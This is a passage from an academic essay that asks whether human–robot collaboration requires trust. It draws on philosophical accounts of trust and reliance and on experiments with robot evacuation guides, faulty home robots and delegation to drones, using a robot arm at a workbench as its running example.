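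On Hawley's account, trust and distrust both involve commitments. You distrust someone when you believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. A robot arm can't promise to hold a bracket until the worker has a grip on it, although its manufacturer can. So on this account, a worker who snatches their hands away whenever the arm moves does not distrust it, and neither did the soldiers who refused to use the combat robot SWORD. This result is strange and suggests that Hawley was analysing something other than what robotics researchers measure with their questionnaires.

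Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied these ideas to AI after an expert group advising the European Commission called for a relationship of trust with it. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three kinds. Affective theories require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative theories require it to be responsible for its actions, so AI meets neither requirement. AI does satisfy rational theories, but Ryan argues that these describe reliance rather than trust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it, since only they can answer for it.

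The distinction can affect how a worker responds to a failure. Suppose the arm drops a bracket on the worker's foot because nobody replaced the gripper pad. A worker who feels let down by the arm may stop using it or try to be more forgiving, while one who sees the arm as a machine that people are supposed to maintain is more likely to ask who skipped the inspection.

Philosophers who separate trust from reliance disagree about whether robots can be trusted or only relied on. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which allows for trust in a robot that counts as an agent. Simion and Kelp go further. As *Beyond the algorithm* describes their view, trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and an AI system can get obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions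 and others from a history of successful performance. A handover arm that has delivered brackets for a year has functions of both kinds, so when it drops a bracket, it fails to meet an obligation. But a shelf also has a designed purpose and perhaps a long record of holding books. Unless something else distinguishes the arm from the shelf, this account makes trustworthiness very easy to attain.

### Trusting a rope

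Nguyen's reply to Baier is more radical, because it applies to objects that are not agents in any sense. Rock climbers talk of trusting a rope, and people who have been through an earthquake say that they no longer trust the ground. They still rely on the ground, having nowhere else to stand, but they can't stop thinking about whether it will hold. Nguyen takes this to be the loss of a real form of trust, with the following definition:

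To trust *X* to do *P* is to have an attitude of not questioning that *X* will do *P*.

The attitude has two layers, a disposition to accept straight away that *X* will do *P* and a disposition to brush off questions about the first disposition. At the bench, a worker who trusts the arm reaches for the bracket while reading the next work order and doesn't look up because one delivery is slightly late. A worker who distrusts it checks every handover. Nguyen also allows for a neutral state, in which the worker doesn't check every time but has no resistance to checking if something seems off. Both dispositions come in degrees, so trust does too.

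Evidence alone doesn't produce this attitude. A novice climber may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying about theirs while climbing. Nguyen describes a training method in which the climber jumps off just above the last anchor point repeatedly until falling becomes boring, and then does the same from a little higher. The boredom is a sign that the climber now trusts the rope as much as the evidence had always justified, though Schoeller and colleagues proposed boredom as a sign of over-reliance.

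Nguyen answers the objection that a rope can't betray anyone by arguing that people also feel betrayed by a failing memory or a shaking hand, which have no good will or commitments either. These feelings are sharp because people act through their memory and hands. When people trust outside things, they make them part of how they act in a similar way, so they react more strongly when a car's steering fails than when a bookshelf collapses. Schoeller and colleagues have a similar idea, that trust extends a person's agency to a partner, but Nguyen's argument doesn't rely on a model of the brain.

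Nguyen also denies that trust in an object is always really trust in its makers. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after everything that has happened to it, not what the manufacturer intended. Similarly, someone working with a robot arm whose gripper pad is worn wants to know whether the arm can still hold things securely. The makers of systems that learn from data may not understand how their own products work, so trusting the makers' understanding would be a mistake.

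Another way to resist Ryan's conclusion is to question whether trust is something an individual grants after sizing up a partner. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who start from how people experience the world, think that trust is usually already present in the way people live together. A newcomer on a line where everybody takes brackets from a robot arm without looking will probably soon do the same, perhaps without ever deciding to. Coliva (2025) makes a related argument in *Hinge trust*, that people have a basic trust before they can form justified beliefs, and that it extends to objects and surroundings. These accounts are better at explaining how people come to trust a robot than at establishing whether they should, since everyone on the line could be wrong about the arm.

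### How much depends on the definition

The table compares five accounts of trust by what they imply for a single handover.

| Account | What trust is | Can a worker trust the arm? | Does every handover require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baier | Relying on another's good will | No | No |
| Hawley | Relying on someone to meet a commitment | No | No |
| Lee and See | An attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals, under uncertainty and vulnerability | Yes | No, a doubtful worker can still take the bracket |
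| Schoeller and colleagues | Confidence in plans that involve the partner | Yes | Almost by definition, to some degree |
| Nguyen | Not questioning that something will do its job | Yes | No, only a handover without checking |

The claim that trust is necessary is false under Baier's and Hawley's definitions, but Schoeller and colleagues never meant that the worker must count on the arm's good will or its promises. Paul Faulkner, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. In predictive trust, a person relies on someone and believes that they will do what is needed. In affective trust, the person also thinks that the other party ought to be dependable and will be dependable for that reason. Schoeller and colleagues need only predictive trust. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, since they could replace "trust" with "confidence"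 throughout without weakening their argument about planning ahead.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters when researchers borrow evidence from human relationships, such as the sequence of stages that ends in faith. A couple may reach faith because each partner has seen that the other cares, which a robot arm can't show. If a worker's attitude to the arm is only a prediction, researchers need to test the sequence on people who work with robots before anyone relies on it.

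Nguyen's definition supports the idea that people can trust a robot, but not the claim that collaboration requires trust. On Nguyen's account, a person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step without trusting it. The crossing is slow and takes all of the person's attention. Workers can take brackets from a robot arm they doubt in the same way, one at a time.

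### Safeguards in place of trust

Social scientists have debated a similar question about cooperation between people. In *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that a society can function well without trust because other things keep people cooperating. Traders who can go to court over a broken contract don't have to trust each other. An employer can give an employee a lot of responsibility without trusting them if the employer monitors their work. In a small community, people keep agreements to protect their reputations. Distrust can even help, since it gives people a reason to build institutions that limit the harm others can do. They give the example of the founders of the United States, whose distrust of government led them to set up checks and balances.

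A trader keeps a contract partly because breaking it would be expensive. Legal and financial incentives affect a robot arm only indirectly, through the manufacturer and the employer, who put physical limits on it. The comparison with human institutions is still useful, because in both cases the weaker party doesn't have to judge the other's character.

An invented calculation shows what a safeguard does to the worker's decision. Suppose a good handover is worth 1 point to the worker and a bad one at full speed costs 9, because the arm may hit a hand. If *p* is the chance of a good handover, reaching for the bracket is worthwhile when

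*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9,

which means that *p* must be above 90%. Now suppose a speed limit and a padded gripper reduce the cost of a bad handover to 1 point. The worker then needs *p* to be above only 50%. The arm is no better at handing over brackets than before, but a worker with serious doubts about it can now reasonably take part.

Safeguards burden workers to different degrees, and some reduce collaboration. A fence protects the worker whatever they think of the arm, but it also prevents the handover. The arm could push brackets through a hatch onto a tray, which would change the job from collaboration to what EU-OSHA calls cooperation. The factory would then avoid the need for trust by removing the moment when each partner depends on the other.

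With a speed limit, the worker and the robot arm can still hand things to each other. An arm moving at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy, and the worker has twice as long to get out of the way, but the line runs slower. The limit also requires no continuous effort from the worker, who can read the next work order while it protects them.

A stop button is different because somebody has to press it. If the worker needs half a second to react, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres before the worker hits the button, and then further while it brakes. At a quarter of that speed, it travels 12.5 centimetres before the worker hits the button. So the button is of little use at close range unless the arm is slow and the worker is watching it. In Nguyen's terms, a worker who watches the arm with a hand near the button does not trust it. They are relying on their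 own attention instead, which they then can't give to bolting brackets.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast between people. If you trust a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follow their car, you seem to have stopped trusting them. If you let your teenager drive your car to a summer job and buy extra insurance, you still trust them. The speed limit is like the insurance, and the constantly watched stop button is like following the friend. So only some safeguards replace trust, while others make it safer to trust.

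An employer's instruction can also keep the work going. The suspicious newcomer on the fast line takes every bracket because the supervisor told them to and they could lose their job for refusing. They are plainly relying on the arm without trusting it, though experiments would have to establish how often people comply with robots they distrust. Instruction can also include training on, for example, which stops require a restart from outside the shared space. Workers can follow this training without having any opinion about whether the arm is good at its job. But a bare order to keep working doesn't make the arm safer, and if workers collaborate with it only because of the order, they bear the whole risk of its mistakes.

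These examples refute the claim that all collaboration requires trust in the robot, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that smooth collaboration does. A speed limit makes surprises less harmful but not less frequent, so a worker who predicts the robot's actions correctly 70% of the time can still plan only one step ahead. An arm that drops every second bracket is also a poor partner, even if it is harmless.

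How far Cook and colleagues' argument applies to robots depends on their narrow definition of trust. According to Woodruff's *Book review* (2008), they hold that trust exists when one party believes that the other has an incentive to serve their interests or "to take his or her interests to heart". Woodruff doubts that incentives can do the latter. A customer may not trust a merchant who delivers only out of fear of the courts by this definition, but does by Lee and See's if the customer expects delivery, partly because of the courts, and would suffer without it.

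*Whom Can We Trust?*, a later volume from the same research programme, describes medieval Maghrebi merchants who traded over long distances and drew up rules for dealing with each other. A trader who cheated was likely to lose friends and status as well as income. The volume says that the rules enabled the merchants to form beliefs about which traders were trustworthy, so they gave the merchants grounds for trust, although one could also say that they made trust unnecessary. A speed limit at the bench can also give grounds for trust, because it lets the worker start with small risks and find out what the arm is like.

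### A record in place of insight

Safeguards limit the harm when a prediction is wrong. A separate argument is that the worker can make good predictions without knowing anything about the arm's inner workings. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. For example, people had justified beliefs based on memory long before anyone studied the brain.

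The philosophers Durán and Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in 2021. They argued that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of an opaque algorithm, even without understanding its steps, if there is good evidence that the algorithm is reliable. Such evidence includes tests of whether the software does what its designers intended, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

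Reliabilism challenges the second step in the argument for trust, that the worker must infer the hidden causes of the robot's behaviour. If the arm has delivered 9,990 of its last 10,000 brackets, the worker has good reason to expect the next one without any theory of how the arm finds the bin. But the worker is still confident in the arm, and Durán and Jongsma write of trusting an algorithm's results. Their argument shows that people can have this confidence without understanding the system, but leaves open whether they can collaborate without it. They also hold that a result's reliability is not enough to justify acting on it. A 99% chance that the arm will stay still might be enough for a worker who wants to wipe the bench, but not for one who wants to put a hand inside the gripper.

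The pause is a harder case than the delivery. In the earlier invented example, a worker who always assumes that the paused arm is yielding follows a rule with a well-documented failure rate of four in ten. Reliabilism does not support reaching in on that basis, but it would support relying on a status lamp that had been accurate in thousands of pauses, even if the worker did not know how the lamp worked.

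The main objection is that a record covers only conditions like those that produced it. Suppose the arm has delivered 300 dry brackets in a row. If its true drop rate were 1%, such a run would have only about a 5% chance of happening, so the worker can be fairly confident that the rate for dry brackets is lower. But the record includes no oily brackets, so by itself it is almost no evidence of how the arm would handle them. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust that rests only on past performance "naïve" because it assumes that the future will be like the past.

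All knowledge of machines depends on that assumption to some extent, including an engineer's. But an engineer who knows that the gripper holds parts by friction can predict that oil will matter before the arm has dropped anything. A worker who has only the arm's record finds out when the arm drops the first oily bracket. Reliabilists can reply that someone should test oily brackets too. That is right, but testing works less well when nobody can list the conditions that matter, and this problem is especially serious for learned policies.

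Nguyen's old rope raises a further difficulty. The manufacturer may have excellent figures for thousands of arms of the same model, but the worker needs to know about one arm with 18 months of wear. That arm's own record is more relevant, though it is smaller and so gives less precise statistics. Neither record is a reliable guide to how the arm will perform tomorrow if its gripper pad wears out tonight.

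### Trust in the people behind the robot

Defenders of the necessity claim can accept much of this and still say that the worker needs to trust someone. A worker who relies on the speed limit, rather than on the arm moving as it should, is counting on the engineers who designed the limiter, the body that certified it and the employer who has it inspected. Baier made the same point about forced labour, writing that even where cooperation rests on coercion, the workers must at least trust "the overseer with his whip to do his bit".

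The handover calculation supports this reply. The speed limit lowered the required chance of success from 90% to 50%, assuming the limit works. If the worker thinks there is a 99% chance that it works, the expected cost of a bad handover is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08 points, and the required chance of success rises only to about 52%. If the worker thinks there is a 50% chance, the expected cost is 5 points and the required chance rises to about 83%. With the safeguard in place, the worker's decision therefore depends less on their opinion of the arm and more on their opinion of the safeguard.

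Trust in the employer or the manufacturer can fit Baier's and Hawley's definitions, although trust in the arm could not. An employer can commit to replacing gripper pads every month, and a manufacturer can care whether its customers are injured. If either knew about a faulty sensor and kept quiet, the worker would have good reason to feel betrayed.

Cook and colleagues have an answer to this. The worker may never have heard of the certifying body, so it's odd to say that they trust it. Further checks, such as inspectors, competitors and courts, might keep the certifier honest, because each has some reason to expose the others' failures. The system can work even if no part of it deserves much trust, but it still needs some trust. *Whom Can We Trust?* recommends healthy scepticism towards government, yet says that an effective state depends on its citizens' confidence and that deep, widespread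 distrust can make cooperation break down. Similarly, if nobody in a factory believed the inspection records, it would presumably be hard to get workers to stand next to a robot arm.

The reply is therefore somewhat persuasive, but it also changes the thesis. Schoeller and colleagues' model concerns a person's beliefs about how the robot will respond. If the worker instead needs confidence in the people who limit and maintain the robot, making its movements friendlier or more predictable addresses only part of the problem, and publishing the inspection record may help more. Doubt about those people also extends to more machines. A worker who sees one arm drop an oily bracket learns something about that arm's grip, but a worker who finds out that the employer skipped six months of inspections has reason to doubt every arm on the line, including those that have never dropped anything.

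## Do people have to trust a robot before they rely on it?

If collaboration requires trust, we would expect almost nobody to willingly rely on a robot they don't trust. A worker who trusts a robot but doesn't use it would not contradict this, because trust can be necessary for reliance without being sufficient.

Most studies report a correlation between trust and reliance, which is a poor test of whether people have to trust a robot before they rely on it. The table shows two invented factories with 100 workers each.

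| | Trust the arm and rely on it | Trust it but don't rely on it | Rely on it without trust | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Factory B | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 0.70 |

Every worker in factory A who relies on the robot arm trusts it, which fits the claim that people must trust a robot before they rely on it. Trust and reliance are only weakly correlated there, though, because most workers who trust the arm have no use for it. In factory B the correlation is strong, but ten workers rely on the arm without trusting it, which contradicts the claim.

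The test also needs a definition of trust that makes it possible to rely on a robot without trusting it. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers on human-robot interaction still don't agree on a definition, and cites a common one that treats trust as a kind of reliance. That definition rules out reliance without trust from the start. Lee and See's definition avoids this problem by defining trust as an attitude.

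Some cases of reliance without trust do less damage to the claim that trust must come first. The suspicious newcomer on the fast line is forced to rely on the arm. A worker who has used the arm for two years may reach for the next bracket out of habit, without deciding to, and may have to make up an answer if a researcher asks whether they trusted the arm. The claim is seriously weakened only if people know they have an acceptable alternative, have something to lose, and still choose a robot they don't trust.

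*Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) states similar conditions in terms of payoffs. Suppose that taking a bracket from the arm is worth 3 points if the arm holds on to it and −5 if the arm drops it, while fetching one by hand is worth 1 point either way. This choice calls for trust because relying on the arm gives the best result if the arm holds on and the worst if it doesn't. In a study, 128 people read short stories about such choices. When a story met Wagner's conditions, they agreed in 93% of their answers that it involved trust. When a story broke at least one condition, they agreed in only 66% of their answers that it did not involve trust. Some of these stories gave the person no control, so people may say that they trusted a robot when they had no choice.

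### How closely trust and reliance go together

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments on automation and found that people who trust it more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, contains an earlier, more detailed version of the review. Patton searched Google Scholar and the main human factors journal and conference for papers on trust and dependence. The review included only studies that asked people about their trust and separately recorded what they did, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its advice.

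The average correlation between trust and dependence was 0.15, with individual results from −0.23 to 0.71. Trust therefore accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much people depended on the automation. The exact average is uncertain because the dissertation gives 0.13 in another place, and weighting its 25 listed correlations by sample size gives about 0.17, but all three averages are small.

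The highest and lowest correlations both come from small samples. The correlation of 0.71 is based on six people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1, and the correlation of −0.23 is based on 18. One study supplies five of the 25 correlations, apparently from overlapping groups of participants. Patton notes that one paper gave a figure for its significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, which would push the average up.

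Trust can also have a strong effect on each person's reliance even when the correlation across people is weak. Suppose one worker's trust rises from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and they go from taking 80 of every 100 brackets from the arm to taking 90. A colleague's trust rises from 5 to 7, and they go from 50 to 60. Both rely on the arm more as their trust grows, but the colleague, who trusts it more, relies on it less than the first worker does, perhaps because the colleague sits closer to the bin.

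Imprecise measures weaken correlations too, though probably not enough to explain this result. If the trust questionnaires had a reliability of 0.7 and the records of behaviour 0.5, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.15. A bigger limitation is that most of these machines were alarms, decision aids or control systems, not robots. An operator who ignores a false alarm isn't within the machine's physical reach, as someone working beside a robot can be.

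People tend to trust a machine more and depend on it more as it becomes more reliable. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. People seem to change their opinion of a machine more readily than they change how they use it. If the same is true when a machine gets worse, some people will keep using it for a while after they stop trusting it.

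### Checking, workload and self-confidence

Trust may have more to do with how people rely on a machine than with whether they do. In Patton's review, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This figure is fragile because it is the unweighted average of three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people. It was −0.14 before Patton dropped a study in which participants had to click to see more information instead of glancing over.

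Better evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), which combined three experiments that tracked where people looked. People who had more trust in the automation's performance checked it less often. Trust in how it worked or in its purpose had no such link. So two workers at a bench might both take every bracket from a robot arm, but the one who doubted its grip would look up more often.

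A heavy workload can make people check automation less even if they don't trust it more. In one experiment that Patton reviews, people looked at the automation less as their workload grew, although they also trusted it less. They presumably had no attention to spare. The worker on the fast line may stop checking the arm for the same reason, and an observer could mistake this for trust.

People also compare the machine with themselves. In Patton's own experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a task of spotting hostile ships, the more people's trust in the automation exceeded their confidence in doing the job alone, the more they used it. By this logic, a worker who rates the arm at 3 out of 10 and themselves at 2 will use it, while one who rates the arm at 7 and themselves at 9 won't, even though the second worker trusts it more. If people decide by this comparison, they don't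 need a fixed amount of trust to rely on a robot.

### A robot guide that fails once

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) gives enough detail to count the people who relied on a robot without reporting that they trusted it. Participants, recruited online, had to get out of two virtual mazes and could choose before each one whether to have a robot guide them. In one version of the experiment, they could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. In the other, the maze was a building in an emergency, and they would "survive" only if they found the exit in time.

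The robot led people straight to the exit, took them on a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It behaved the same way in the second maze as in the first. Going without the robot was a real alternative, because the instructions said that people without one typically earned about half the bonus, or survived about half the time.

The next table covers the second maze. Each row has 90 people, all of whom had used the robot in the first one.

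| | Reported trust and used the robot | Reported trust but didn't use it | Used it without reporting trust | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 44 | 4 | 23 | 19 | 0.42 |
| Emergency | 48 | 1 | 12 | 29 | 0.73 |

About a third of the robot's users in the bonus version, and a fifth in the emergency version, did not report trusting it. If trust were strictly necessary for using it, both fractions should be close to zero.

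There are two reasons to discount some of these cases. "Without reporting trust" includes people who said trust played no part in their decision, which is different from distrust. Also, the question was about their trust at the time of the choice, but they answered it after the second maze. By then, 20 of the 23 and 10 of the 12 had watched the robot fail twice, and some may have denied trust they had felt a minute earlier.

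Their stated motives matter even more. Of the 23, 12 said they were curious, as did 8 of the 12, and someone who follows a robot to see what it will do next isn't relying on it to get out of the building. In his later review, Wagner writes that people who did not trust the robot kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance. The published comments only partly support this. In the bonus version, seven people who gave that reason said they trusted the robot, and only two said they didn't.

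Still, a few clear counterexamples remain. Two people in the emergency version followed a robot they did not report trusting because they thought it would do better than they could alone, and another called following it a logical choice rather than a matter of trust. Their position makes sense because, if about half of people get out alone, following the robot is worthwhile as soon as its chance of success is above 50%. Somebody who put that chance at 55% would have reason to follow the robot but might hesitate to say they trusted it.

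Trust and use fell by more similar amounts when the stakes were higher. After the robot failed in the first maze, the share of people who reported trust fell by 53 percentage points in both versions. The share who used the robot fell by 30 points in the bonus version and by about 50 in the emergency version. More people refused to use the robot from the start in the emergency version, and many of them wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

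One mistake had a similarly large effect in a virtual office. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, a robot led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a pointless loop through another room. A fire alarm then went off, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. Of those whose robot had gone straight to the room, 71% followed it to an exit, compared with 24% of those whose robot had taken the loop.

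An apology or a promise to do better got people to follow the robot again if it came during the alarm, but had no significant effect if it came right after the loop. Telling people "This exit is closer" also worked, even though the exit was about as far away as the other one. Robinette and colleagues call this repairing trust, but they analysed only whether people followed the robot, because following and reported trust had gone together in the mazes. A well-timed sentence might get people to follow a robot without making them trust it, so these results can't show whether trust had to come back first.

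### Following a robot through smoke

The same group got very different results in a real building. Georgia Tech's news release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers read in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

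*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform poorly a few minutes before. The other volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. Wagner's later figures imply that only two neither followed the robot nor waited beside it. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not go back the way they had come.

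People had good reason to distrust the robot and followed it anyway, which looks like strong evidence that reliance doesn't require trust, though they may have trusted it despite its record. When the researchers asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner thinks they inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. If so, their answers can't show whether they trusted the robot before they followed it.

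Some participants may not have believed in the danger. Several attributed the smoke to the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but did not feel at risk. A person who thinks nothing can go wrong doesn't need to trust the robot, so following it would be little evidence of trust. However, Wagner reports that people followed the robot whether or not they found the situation realistic, so disbelief can't fully explain why they followed it.

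They may also have been obeying the researchers. Participants had been told at the start of the experiment to follow this robot, and nobody had withdrawn the instruction. The robot had an official-looking label, and according to Georgia Tech's release, it may have become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Participants who went where it pointed may have trusted the university not to lead them into a fire, just as the worker at the bench may trust the people who inspect the arm more than the arm itself.

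The best explanation for the gap between the real and the virtual building may be that people in the smoke did not notice they had a choice. Many never saw the exit sign and looked almost only at the robot. In the virtual office, the instructions said that participants could take any path, and the screen clearly showed a sign for another exit nearby. Of the 149 people there who did not follow the robot, 126 went to that exit. Wagner accepts that if people did not sense a choice, the emergency in the real building may not have called for trust at all.

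Comparing the two settings can't resolve this, because they differed in too many other ways. The real building had smoke, a physical robot and researchers nearby, while the virtual one had a countdown and paid volunteers at home. A simple check would have been to have half of the people in the smoke read a notice about both exits beforehand.

### Doing what a robot asks

Politeness is another reason people go along with a robot, and it probably affected an experiment with a home robot. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people interacted with a robot that either worked correctly or had obvious faults, and the robot then made some unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but the faults hardly changed whether they did what it asked.

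The University of Hertfordshire's press release about the experiment, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, lists some of the robot's requests to the 40 participants, including throwing away a pile of unopened letters, pouring orange juice into a plant pot and logging in to somebody else's password-protected laptop. It reports 89.4% compliance and concludes that most people will "blindly follow" a robot. Since 89.4% of 40 isn't a whole number, the figure is presumably an average over several requests.

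Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness to do what the robot asked depended on the request, in particular on whether they could undo its effects, so "blindly" is too strong a word. Participants evidently considered the consequences, even if the robot's faults had little influence on them. They were also guests in a university-owned house, where the letters, the plant and the laptop were not theirs and refusing might have spoiled the experiment.

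Complying with a robot's request is also different from relying on the robot. A person who pours juice into a plant pot at a robot's request isn't counting on it to do anything for them. If the arm at the bench asked the worker to pass it a rag, the worker might do so even if they thought it was useless.

In an experiment Wagner describes, a robot stood outside a locked dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals did about 80% of the time when the robot was made to look like it was delivering food. Fifteen people recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. They can't have trusted it much, so they are counterexamples to the idea that people must trust a robot before they cooperate with it. But the robot wasn't helping them with anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether people must trust a robot before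 they depend on it for their own work.

### Handing over control to a drone

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues tested a decision closer to relying on a robot. They had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone that searched for targets, made maps and fought fires. Each time, the player could let the drone choose where to go or give up some points to steer it themselves. Half of the players believed that another person was making the drone's choices.

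The drones differed in ability and in how much risk they took. A capable drone always succeeded at searching in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms, while a poor one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. A risk-seeking drone would go for many targets even if it was likely to fail. Players watched the outcomes of five searches, then had to decide about mapping and firefighting without seeing any results from those tasks.

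Trust alone was a poor guide to whether players handed over control. A statistical model that also included players' own preferences and their beliefs about the drone's ability and attitude to risk fitted their decisions much better, by 82 points on Akaike's criterion, where a gap of 10 is already large. Players who liked risk were more willing to hand over to a drone they thought liked it too, while cautious players were less willing to hand over to such a drone. Part of the improvement comes from including the players' own preferences, so the 82-point gap overstates how much their beliefs about the drone mattered.

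Players also trusted a supposed human operator more than the robot but did not hand over control to the human significantly more often. Still, the full model became 37 points worse without the part of trust that beliefs about ability and risk could not explain.

Xie and colleagues conclude that overall trust is not enough to settle a decision to delegate. It could still be necessary, but testing that would require knowing how often players with very low trust handed over control, which they do not report. As in factory A, trust could fail to predict most decisions even if nearly everyone who delegated had it.

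The players may have been judging the drone for a particular job. A person who trusts it to photograph a forest in the rain may not trust it to put out a fire there, and a single rating of overall trust combines the two. Workers at the bench may say they don't trust the arm because they are thinking of oily parts, then willingly take a dry bracket from it. A study that recorded only their general answer would count this as reliance without trust, although they do trust the arm with dry brackets.

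### Which version of the claim survives

People can rely on a machine without trusting it if they have no good alternative or little to lose. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, students placed little trust in AI systems but relied on them heavily, because the systems were available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. They trusted human experts much more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. The students were using AI for help with their studies, where they can check or discard a bad answer. This is harder to do with a robot arm's movement once it has happened.

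The claim holds up better when people have a real choice and feel that something is at stake. In the emergency maze, 48 of the 60 people who chose to use the robot again said they trusted it, compared with one of the 30 who chose not to. This supports a weaker claim, that people who are free to refuse a risky robot usually rely on it only if they trust it. The exceptions were the few who followed the robot as the better of two doubtful options, which was not irrational. None of these experiments tested whether trust makes collaboration smoother at a workbench, but the evidence on where people look fits that view, since a worker who doesn't have to check the arm can do something else.

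A study could decide between the strict and the weaker claim by measuring, before people act, whether they trust the robot with the specific part, not just in general. Suppose 40 workers each do 100 handovers with a real robot arm. Before each handover, they see whether the part is dry or oily, rate the chance that the arm will deliver it, and say whether they trust the arm with it. They then choose on a screen, with no researcher in the room, whether to take the part from the arm or fetch it by hand. They lose some pay for each dropped part, which gives them something to lose without risking injury.

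Asking workers about trust might change whether they choose to use the arm, because people like to be consistent. The researchers could leave the question out of a random half of the handovers and check whether workers used the arm equally often with and without it.

Varying the effort of fetching the part would be most informative. If trust is strictly necessary, workers who have just said they don't trust the arm should almost never choose it, whether fetching takes five seconds or a minute. If they never used the arm in 300 independent choices, the true rate would very probably be below about 1%. The real upper limit would be somewhat higher, because each worker makes many of the choices and so they aren't fully independent. But if these workers chose the arm 5% of the time when fetching took five seconds and 60% of the time when it took a minute, trust would be one consideration that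 people weigh against others.

The same study could test the claim about smooth collaboration by recording how often workers looked up at the arm and how many parts they laid out in advance. It could also compare two arms that drop the same number of parts, one dropping only oily parts and the other dropping parts at random. If Schoeller and colleagues are right that trust is confidence in how a partner will respond, workers should plan further ahead with the first arm.

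## Do people need to know why a robot acts, or only what it will do?

A worker who has noticed that the robot arm drops oily brackets but almost never drops dry ones can wipe the oily ones or fetch them by hand, without knowing that the gripper holds parts by friction. But the second step in the argument for trust is that people must infer the hidden causes of a robot's behaviour. Whether this worker has done so depends on what counts as a cause.

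### Regularity, purpose and mechanism

The table shows three things the worker might work out about the arm's safety stops.

| What the worker infers | Example | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| A regularity | The arm stops when my hand comes near and moves again when I pull back | The next stop, if conditions stay the same |
| A purpose | The arm is trying not to hit me | Behaviour in new situations, if the arm works properly |
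| A mechanism | A scanner measures distance, and the controller halts the arm below 30 centimetres | When the arm will fail to stop, for example because something blocks the scanner |

Schoeller and colleagues don't require the worker to know how the robot works. In a generative model, a hidden cause can be anything that helps predict what people observe, even a state as vague as "about to move again". If recognizing a regularity is enough, the second step is easy to accept, but it gives designers little reason to explain how a robot works. Schoeller and colleagues' account of benevolence requires more, because the worker can't judge whether the robot arm's goals match their own without some idea of what those goals are.

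### Predicting a robot by its purpose

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics and what they know about the object's materials. From the design stance, they assume it will do what its designer built it to do, as when someone sets an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it can sense, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if its beliefs were true.

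Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves from its code, but a decent player who assumes it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett considers this assumption justified if it predicts reliably, whether or not the computer has any inner experience.

The same strategy can help at the bench. Suppose someone swaps the bracket and hinge bins while a cardboard box blocks the arm's camera. A worker who knows only that the arm brings a bracket whenever the order calls for one will expect a bracket, but a worker who thinks "it still believes the brackets are on the left" will expect the arm to reach left and come back with a hinge. Dragan and colleagues' model of legible motion is a mathematical version of this stance, since its observer assumes the arm pursues a goal efficiently.

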